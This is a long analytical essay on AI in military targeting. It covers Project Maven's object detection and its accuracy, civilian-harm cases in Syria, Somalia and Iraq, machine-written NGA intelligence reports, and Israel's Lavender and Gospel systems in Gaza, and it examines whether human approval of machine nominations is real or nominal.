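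Within these limits, commanders have a duty to rely on machine output, and that duty is stronger for warnings than for target nominations. If a program estimates a 30 percent chance that children are in the house, a reasonable commander holds fire and looks again, because a false alarm usually causes only a delay. If the same program estimates a 90 percent chance of a drone post, that estimate still has to overcome a presumption against attack.

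## Object detection and machine-written reports in US intelligence

Project Maven, the US Department of Defense's best-known AI programme, began because of the shortage of analysts that Votel described. By 2017 American drones were sending back more video than people could watch. On 26 April that year Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo that set up a team to bring AI into military work much faster. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the team's first project was software to sort video from surveillance drones. According to the Department of Defense, the team started with 38 classes of objects for the software to detect, chosen largely with the war against Islamic State in mind.

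Military Embedded Systems reported that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, hoped one analyst would eventually do twice or even three times as much work, which is a form of acceleration. A later budget document, the Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, describes a programme to "augment and automate" the handling of drone video. Automating a task, unlike augmenting it, takes it away from the analyst, so the phrase covers substitution as well.

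Maven's software reached the field in December 2017. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), it helped special operations analysts identify objects in video from small ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, and the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. Google, an early contractor, left in 2018 after its staff protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Maven has since grown into a platform for much of the targeting cycle, but object detection remains one of its foundations.

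### From pixels to labelled boxes

A computer receives a video frame as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. A detector is a program that turns this grid into a list of rectangles, each with a position in the frame, a label such as "vehicle", and a score between 0 and 1.

To build a detector, people first draw boxes around objects in many thousands of frames and label each object. During training, the program produces its own boxes for the same frames. Training software compares these with the human ones and adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that the next attempt comes slightly closer. After many rounds, the early stages of the calculation respond to edges and corners, and the later stages respond to arrangements of edges, such as the outline and shadow of a lorry. On a new frame, the detector generates many overlapping boxes,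 keeps the highest-scoring one for each apparent object, and discards every box that scores below a threshold people have set. Other software then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that an analyst sees a single moving vehicle.

A detector can miss an object that is there or mark one that isn't, which is called a false detection. Raising the detector's confidence threshold reduces false detections but increases misses. This trade-off is harder to manage with video because there are so many frames. At thirty frames a second, a detector that draws one false box in every 10,000 frames will draw about eleven an hour. One analyst watching one drone can tolerate that, but a headquarters with twenty feeds would get more than two hundred an hour.

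An analyst who sees the image can dismiss a false detection in seconds, but a reader who receives only the label and coordinates cannot. Misses are harder to catch because the detector marks nothing on the screen. Analysts who have come to look only where there are boxes will not find a rocket launcher or a child in a courtyard that the detector missed. If they overlook the child, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low, and no one will have reason to doubt it.

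Correctly detecting an object does little to establish whether attacking it would be lawful. When software labels an object "vehicle", someone still has to use other evidence to determine whether it is an enemy vehicle.

There can be few steps between detecting an object and using a weapon against it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This was assistance because the soldiers had the images in front of them, but the program was already nominating targets as well as detecting objects.

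### How accurate were the detectors?

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven's object detection range from below 10 percent to about 80 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the highest figure, citing a report that a week after combat trials began, in December 2017, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. In her 2026 book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the first generation of models was below 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Her figures are taken here from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny of an article that draws on the book.

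Both accounts may be true. Jack Shanahan, the general who directed the project, explained at the time that the places where a detector is deployed differ from those in its training video. International Business Times UK reported that he mentioned more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals absent from the earlier footage. Analysts corrected the detector's mistakes, and engineers used the corrections to retrain the model. A detector might therefore perform badly on arrival, fairly well a week later, and badly again at the next base.

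In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg and repeated in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article also describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

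These reports do not define "accuracy", so the 60 percent figure is hard to use. It could mean that the software missed forty of every hundred objects, or that forty of every hundred labels were wrong. A missed object is mostly a lost opportunity, unless it is a civilian, while a wrong label can lead to an attack on the wrong target. The comparison with human analysts also does not account for time. A paper from the Modern War Institute (2026) observes that algorithms can outperform people at finding objects at scale but are not necessarily more accurate. Software that is right 60 percent of the time will still find things in ten thousand images that human analysts, though more accurate, would never have opened.

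Human analysts who are right 84 percent of the time are still wrong about one time in six. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials attribute the bombing of a school in Iran to people who failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Software that compares old and new images might have found these changes.

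These figures are old, and today's detectors are probably better, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison with people. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019) examined the programme but is classified. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery and had taken over Maven's computer vision, announced a scheme for accrediting such models. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as saying that the scheme evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a developer's procedures for building and testing a model. This is a sensible check, but it does not give a commander an error rate for the terrain of an upcoming operation.

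### A correct detection at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Maven software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on the vehicle. Shabibi credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's part in the raid.

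A survivor named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR's investigation.

If these accounts are right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road, and an accuracy test would record a success for the software and a miss for the people. The error was in judging the vehicle to be a threat, and the detector contributed only the vehicle's position and movement to that judgement. If the software had been worse, the two men might well have got home. Improving detection therefore doesn't necessarily reduce civilian harm, because each additional correct detection gives people something else they may misjudge.

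The detection appears to have been assistance, since nothing would have happened without the commander's order. Whether it actually was depends on what the commander saw and how long the commander had to look at it. Soldiers on the ground were in danger, and a car near the compound could have been bringing reinforcements. If someone followed the car on video and judged how it was behaving, a person made the decision, perhaps badly. If the commander had only the alert, the order begins to resemble nominal approval. It is unclear from public accounts which of these happened. The software neither sped up an analyst's work nor replaced an analyst, because no one had been watching that vehicle.

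### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

One raid cannot show whether Maven made civilians safer or less safe overall. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, has tried to find out by studying the American campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of Shabibi's article that Airwars published, compares the two years before Maven arrived at the Somali airbase of Baledogle with the two years after. It takes the arrival date, December 2017, from Manson.

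Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in the earlier period, which killed at least 25 civilians, and 153 in the later period, which killed at least 79. The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Had the rate stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the additional strikes and 19 to the rise in deaths per strike. Maven could be responsible for the 35 only if it caused the additional strikes, which is possible in principle because one of its purposes was to find more targets.

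The dates are evidence against this. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to Amnesty International UK, US forces carried out 34 strikes in the remaining nine months of that year, more than in the previous five years together and equivalent to about 45 a year. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites a count by the think tank New America of 47 strikes in 2018, the first full year with Maven in the country. The campaign had therefore already reached its new pace before Maven arrived. The comparison doesn't show this because its "before" period combines about fifteen months under the old rules, when strikes were less frequent, with about nine months under the new ones.

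The new rules could also explain why the average strike became deadlier. Commanders had needed "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, but the directive required only "reasonable certainty" (Amnesty International, 2023). Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said forces could now target men on the basis of age, sex, location and closeness to al-Shabaab. US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, denied that this was its standard. The same investigation attributes five civilian deaths to US strikes in October and November 2017, after the rules changed and before Maven arrived. Three of the dead were farmers who had been irrigating their land at night.

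Shabibi's article itself names the looser rules as a contributing factor, along with approval by lower-ranking commanders and a greater use of private contractors.

It is also unclear how much of the "after" period involved Maven. A Lawfare review of Manson's book says that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. Some of the 153 strikes therefore took place while Maven was disconnected, and nobody outside the military knows how many.

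The samples are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so part of the apparent change in harm may reflect a change in how thoroughly people recorded it. The same page puts the civilian deaths that US forces have confirmed, or that at least two credible sources support, at 91 to 167 since 2007. The two periods in the Maven comparison add up to a minimum of 104, so the comparison probably includes incidents with weaker or contested evidence. US forces admit to five civilian deaths in the whole campaign. Unlike Airwars, New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) found no reports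 of civilian casualties for that year up to August. The counts probably also miss some deaths, because al-Shabaab restricts reporters and bans smartphones with cameras in the areas where many of the bombs fall.

The figures support Shabibi's central claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They offer almost as little evidence that Maven increased harm. They do not rule out that it prevented some deaths, because more people might have died under looser rules without it. Separating Maven's effect from that of the rules would require comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

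### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone had killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that month that machine learning had helped to find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

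One of the strikes hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq. The blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. The Department of Defense later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent the family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified al-Rawi as that civilian. The investigators asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error.

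A spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then added that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described.

According to Airwars, the second statement appears to contradict the first. The two can be reconciled only if investigators found no indication that computer vision was used because they had no record of where it was used, which would make the first statement nearly worthless. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of whether strikes harmed civilians, and reports that none of them explored the technology behind the choice of target.

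AI quite possibly had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. The car may have been a lawful target that an analyst found without AI, and the planners may have failed to see a man standing near it in the dark. Or a detector may have found the car and missed the man. These failures call for different remedies. Without records, the military cannot choose a remedy or tell the family which failure occurred, and no one can say whether the decision involved assistance or delegation.

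A log could supply the missing information by recording which version of which model proposed or confirmed a target, what score it gave, which images a person opened before approving the target, and what other evidence there was. Computers already produce most of this information. The log would help show whether staff had taken feasible precautions, and it would make the Somalia comparison possible.

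### Reports that no analyst writes

Whitworth told a conference in June 2025 that the NGA had adopted a standard template that labels every AI-generated product "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, meaning intelligence from images and maps). "No human hands actually participate in that particular template and that particular dissemination," he said, according to Breaking Defense.

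Whitworth said the agency had "now adopted" the template. According to Station HYPO, a site that reposted the report, such products were already circulating at the highest levels of government. ExecutiveGov adds that he wanted the president, the secretary of defense and the combatant commanders, who lead US forces in each region, to understand what the label means. The evidence that the agency carried out its plan is its own director's word, which is good evidence that the reports exist but poor evidence of how many there are or how well they work.

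Their contents are less certain. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* gives the agency's goal as building models that generate "high-quality and useful detections and reports". The simplest such report would need no language model, because software could fill in a form with the name of an airfield, the time of the image and the number of aircraft that a detector had counted. But a week before Whitworth's remarks, Smith (2025), in *NGA to Roll Out Generative AI for Geospatial Data Analysis*, described how the agency was preparing for generative AI, which can write free text and combine several sources. The label covers both kinds of report, and a reader would have reason to trust them differently.

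"No human hands" refers only to producing the report and sending it out. People chose the sensors, trained the model and decided who receives its output, and a person reads the report. The automation removes the analyst who used to look at the image, decide what was worth mentioning, and write it down.

This is substitution at the level of the task, and a person still decides whether to use force. Most of the AI use that the same agency describes is different. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes an NGA official named Markham on getting information to analysts in minutes instead of hours. The analysts still do the analysis, so this is acceleration. Both arrangements can operate in the same building and use the same detector.

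Whitworth suggested that the NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to apply such a label routinely. Other agencies may still issue machine-written reports occasionally or without a label, so a reader at a headquarters cannot assume that an unlabelled report had a human author.

### How a summary can steer a decision

Suppose a commander must decide tonight whether to bomb a bridge, and four reports have come in. An object detector has counted forty vehicles near the bridge through thin cloud, with confidence scores of around 0.6. Two allied services have each passed on an intercept of the same telephone call, in which a man says that tanks are coming. A drone crew has seen people with bundles walking along the road. A language model condenses the reports into one sentence: "Multiple sources confirm an armoured column of about forty vehicles approaching the bridge."

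The summary omits the people with bundles. They are the best reason to wait, though they may have seemed irrelevant to a question about vehicles, and a commander who never hears of them cannot take them into account. The summary also cites "multiple sources", which is true of the reports as a whole, but the only evidence for tanks is one man on a telephone. Finally, it describes a confirmed armoured column, when the program had identified vehicles with only moderate confidence.

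The commander can still say no, but the summary has already left out the reasons for doing so. Unless the commander can easily get to the original reports and has time to open them, the summary has partly determined the decision, even though it contains no recommendation.

Tired staff officers have always written bad summaries, and some have bombed bridges on the basis of them. But an organisation can deal with a human author more easily, because the commander can phone the analyst and ask how we know about the tanks, and the analyst may remember the people on the road. A language model will also answer that question, but its answer is newly generated text that needs checking against the originals, as the summary does. The remedy, which is fairly well understood, is to attach every claim to its source, carry the scores and caveats forward, and count reports that share an origin as one.

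The NGA's label helps with part of this, because it shows readers that no analyst checked the product, though not how often such products are wrong. The label can also be lost when an analyst at another headquarters copies the vehicle count into a briefing. The briefing needs no label because it has a human author, so the count looks as though someone had checked it.

### Do analysts lose skill or gain time?

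According to the NGA, machines "liberate analysts to focus on critical projects and intelligence assessments". The claim has some merit. Searching hours of video for lorries is miserable work, and Trajectory Magazine points out that tedious labelling leads to burnout and to errors from fatigue. Analysts who no longer do this work may well think better about what the lorries are being used for.

In 2017, however, Cukor hoped that an analyst would get through three times as much video. An analyst who does so has not moved on to harder work and has less time for each object the detector finds. In a war, the analyst's superiors are likely to want the extra output.

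The opposing worry, which follows from Dekker and Woods's argument, is that analysts who no longer search raw images will lose the ability to judge them, or never acquire it. Analysts improved Maven's detector in the field by correcting its mistakes, which they could recognise because they had spent years looking at drone video without it. If their successors have only ever seen video with the detector's boxes on it, fewer of them will have the skill to correct it.

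Both claims could hold for different people. A senior analyst who has spent ten years studying raw imagery saves time and keeps her skill at reading it, at least for a while. A recruit saves the same time but has not yet developed that skill. The time savings appear at once, but the loss of skill appears perhaps a decade later, when the senior analysts retire, so an agency that measures only this year's output will miss it. Machine-written reports carry the greater risk because analysts who use object detection still look at pictures, while no one gets practice from a report that a machine writes.

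The size of the loss is unknown, but it would not be difficult to measure. In 2024 the Pentagon had a figure of 84 percent for human analysts. It could give analysts a comparable set of images every year with the detector switched off, score recruits and veterans separately, and see whether the figure falls.

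## Target nomination by Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had been shifting from analysts to engineers for years before the war in Gaza. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, reports that by October 2023 about 60 percent of the unit held engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier, and that it had cut Arabic specialists. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, had published a book under a pen name in which he called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

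The Israeli military's Gospel program (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings, tunnels and other objects as targets. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Hamas governed Gaza and led the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerts an officer when a chosen person comes home. Most of what is known about how the programs are used comes from anonymous officers, and the military denies much of what they say.

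### From training data to a strike

The Gospel combines the results of hundreds of smaller predictive algorithms, according to The Washington Post. They search a shared store of intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric with which Hamas hid digging for buried rockets, and a former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets the coordinates that the program returns, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's stock of targets ready for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in the war of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which quotes him, reports that the Gospel also recommends attacks on the homes of suspected militants.

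+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, gives the fullest description of Lavender. Engineers first gave the program data on known militants, and it learned which characteristics they shared. Sariel's book gives examples of characteristics such a program could use, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. Lavender then looked for the characteristics it had learned in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and everybody who scored above it became a potential target.

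An officer then checked the name and entered it into Where's Daddy? or a similar program. These programs followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family's house. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with the permitted number and chose a bomb. An aircraft then attacked the house, usually at night. Sometimes nobody had checked again before the attack, and the man had already left.

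Some errors began with the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers counted civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as Hamas operatives. The program would then treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. Other errors arose when phones changed hands. If a fighter gave his phone to his brother, the tracking program followed the brother on the basis of the fighter's rating.

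### What a lower threshold does to the list

Suppose a program rates 10,000 men in a town, 300 of whom are militants. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical of such ratings.

| Threshold | Names on the list | Militants | Others | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 70 | 260 | 200 | 60 | 23% |
| 50 | 660 | 260 | 400 | 61% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 makes the list six times as long but less than triples the number of militants on it, because ordinary men vastly outnumber militants and many of them look slightly suspicious. The men added last are also much less likely to be militants than the average man on the list. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 adds 400 men, 340 of whom are not militants.

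According to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B., when too few people scored high enough to meet the military's demand for targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. At some settings the program began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. B. said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number depended on the score at which officers counted someone as a Hamas operative.

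### Twenty seconds and 10 percent

Abraham's article relies on the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify these accounts. The Guardian published a similar report, reproduced in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, but it relied on the same six officers, whose testimony Abraham had shared. Four of the six gave the figure of 37,000.

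The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The military then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without examining the raw intelligence or why the program had selected a person. B. said he "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

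Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Each percentage point of error would mean 370 people wrongly listed, so a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700. These figures don't estimate deaths, because nobody has claimed that the military attacked, or even checked, everyone on the list.

The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre early in the war. At 20 seconds per name, the 206 hours of checking come to 41 minutes per soldier. They could have spent an hour on every name in a little over ten twelve-hour shifts. They had other work, including the buildings nominated by the Gospel, but a shortage of staff doesn't seem to explain why each name got only 20 seconds. One of Abraham's sources gave a different reason: a junior militant did not deserve an intelligence officer's time. If an hour per name was feasible, it is hard to see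 how 20 seconds could satisfy the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

The 10 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. It has one advantage over a maker's test results, because the staff sampled names that Lavender had actually selected, so the figure already reflects how rare militants are in the population. But if they sampled 300 names, for example, chance alone could move the result by about three points either way, which is more than 1,100 people. The staff also reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which could include a civilian clerk in a Hamas-run ministry. Most importantly, the result applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample.

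Lavender's error rate was probably higher than 10 percent when its list was longest. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names had been correct, the list would have contained 33,300 militants. +972 Magazine gives the Israeli estimate of Hamas's membership as about 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had identified almost every member of both groups. Both figures are rough, so the comparison is only a reason to doubt the 90 percent accuracy figure.

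### The military's reply

The military rejected the allegations in a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, a spokesman named Shoshani added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target.

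In a longer account, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) also describes the Gospel, saying that it suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst examines the sources behind the suggestion, and an authorised officer reviews the result. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Neither tool may be the only basis for identifying a target.

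Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers describe what they did. Both can be true, since soldiers under pressure may skip a step that their orders prescribe. A standing procedure therefore cannot refute the allegation that approval was nominal in practice.

The military's reply is weakest in its claims about the software. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he also insisted that people made the decisions. Three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scores a person's likelihood of being a militant. Perhaps one program calculates the scores and another stores them, and soldiers use one name for both, but the military has not said so. The military's description of the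 Gospel has changed too. In a November 2023 statement quoted by +972 Magazine, its spokesperson said the system used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Armies tend to boast about new technology, so this earlier description may be exaggerated.

### Later reporting on the checks

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people for the Post investigation, some of whom may also have spoken to Abraham. They said that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, which is far longer than 20 seconds. Two of them said that before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and that the military reduced this to one when it began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Another person said that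 at times the only check was that the target was male. He accepted that in a war "they cut the work in half", but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They hold that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They cite Dwoskin's article, which supports them only in part. It shows that many checks took much longer, but it also repeats the claim that officers sometimes checked only a target's sex. Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders set the standard. But B. said that he spent 20 seconds, under a protocol that people had adopted, not that the software gave him only that long.

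Very short checks therefore probably happened in some units and for low-ranking targets, while other targets received hours of work. Nobody outside the military can say how common the short checks were. Even Abraham's sources disagree about the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said the military began to track everyone on Lavender's list only a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza.

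Short checks also deprive engineers of the kind of corrections that improved Maven in the field. An officer who checks only that the target's voice is male will not learn that the target is a plumber, and so cannot report the error. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

### Assistance on one account, delegation on the other

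Suppose Lavender gives a man a rating of 85. According to the military, an analyst would then check the intercepts behind the rating. If the analyst found that the man's phone had belonged to his cousin until August, the analyst would remove him from consideration. If the evidence held up, a second officer would review it and a commander would weigh the strike. Each of them could disagree with the software based on the evidence, so Lavender would be providing assistance. It would also accelerate the work, because analysts would still identify the target but spend less time searching.

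According to Abraham's sources, an officer hears a male voice and passes the name on. He would have rejected a woman, so his check can catch one kind of mistake, but the procedure gives him no way to tell whether this man is a militant. The rating determines that, and his approval is nominal. The decision about membership has been delegated to the same program that was previously giving assistance, with the same rating. This is also substitution, because no person now does what officers called "incrimination", gathering evidence that someone belonged to the armed wing.

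The Washington Post reports that analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the basis for it. This makes the second account a less clear case of delegation than one in which the software doesn't show that information. But Abraham's sources said that they had to treat Lavender's choice essentially as an order, and an officer in that position has little freedom to refuse, whatever he could find by clicking.

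The commander might still catch a poorly supported nomination before approving it, if the commander could see how weak the evidence was. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's predictions from information supplied by people, and one doubted that even the report writers always knew which was which. A commander who cannot tell a rating from an informant's statement doesn't know which targets need closer review.

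The handling of many targets probably fell between the two accounts. If an analyst had one human source to compare with Lavender's prediction, and time to judge whether that source was reliable, the software was assisting a decision based on little evidence. The evidence about the Gospel is less specific. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person went over its targets but "need not spend a lot of time on them", and another said that his superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. An analyst can look for a rocket launcher in a photograph, but a photograph is of little use when the Gospel proposes a family home because of who supposedly lives there.

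### What policy caused and what the software caused

The military's rules would have led to many of the civilian deaths that critics attribute to Lavender even if the program had made no mistakes. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that an order gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The order also allowed attacks on rank-and-file militants at home among their relatives. According to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the change came within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The Forward reports that the military told the Times it had changed its rules but had kept to the law.

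One of Abraham's sources described a typical house as containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the military bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and Lavender has misidentified ten of the men as militants. The bombs kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. With a perfect program, the military would spare those ten men's houses and kill 900 civilians. If it kept the faulty program but attacked each man only when he was alone, it would kill ten civilians. In this example, the rule about where to attack affects civilian deaths far more than the error rate does.

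The choice of weapon was also a matter of policy. Three of Abraham's sources said that the military used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive ones, and that these brought down the whole house. The military replied that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, but that claim covers all strikes and does not show what it dropped on junior militants. B. also recalled that the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after the first week, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", and then rose again. The pace of bombing evidently changed with this limit, which a person had to set.

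The software's main contribution was to supply names and addresses. Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so an order to kill all of them would have been hard to carry out by hand. According to +972 Magazine, the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in the 2014 war and ten days in the 2021 war, at 100 to 200 attacks a day. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or more than 400 a day. It began with a target bank that analysts had built over years, and about half of its targets in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings that it attacked to put pressure on Hamas. Automation therefore probably does more to explain how the bombing could continue at that pace than how it began.

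Software also affected the count of civilians. A soldier told the Post about a program that his unit used for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It estimated the number of people in the district from the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that number by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 percent or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision. At 25 percent, a building that normally housed 80 people would seem to contain 20. If 60 people had gathered there for shelter, the light would still be green, and an officer keeping to a limit of 20 could unknowingly exceed it threefold. The program also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat.

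Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact estimates. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on such estimates when judging proportionality could make civilian harm seem normal.

### The argument about systematic killing

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), dispute the common defence that autonomous weapons will kill more humanely than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. They point out that much of the worst killing in history was systematic and did not depend on rage. In their view, killing through autonomous systems weakens restraint because it encourages people to place less value on the lives of those targeted and erodes the moral agency of those who kill.

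That argument was about autonomous weapons, but B.'s testimony illustrates it well. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Another officer called the low-ranking men on the list "garbage targets".

The reply is that the argument is really an objection to policy. Governments compiled lists of people to kill long before they had computers, and an army with strict rules could use Lavender to find a few commanders and target no one else. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) records that critics called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", but even they accused it of enabling a state policy. Abraham's sources also said that the military later stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure, and no one suggests that this required deleting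 Lavender. The policy was not especially dispassionate either, since two of the officers spoke of revenge.

This reply is right about who is to blame, but it understates what the software changed. Before the war, an officer who wanted to kill a man at home had to gather evidence against him, find his address and establish when he was there. The work was slow enough that the military reserved it for senior figures, and someone had to learn something about each of them. This labour protected civilians, though nobody had designed it to do so. Once it was gone, an officer whose attack fell through could move on to the next target. As one officer put it, "You have another 36,000 waiting." An army that wants the old restraint back now has to write it into its rules, for instance by fixing the threshold and requiring a minimum of independent evidence for every name.

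## Experiments on whether people correct machine advice

A rule that requires independent evidence for every name helps only if the person who reads the evidence sometimes rejects a name the machine nominated. Wartime reports rarely show how often that happens, because outsiders don't know which nominations were wrong. In experiments, researchers plant the wrong answers themselves, so they can count how often people who are free to overrule a machine do so, and how often those people are right.

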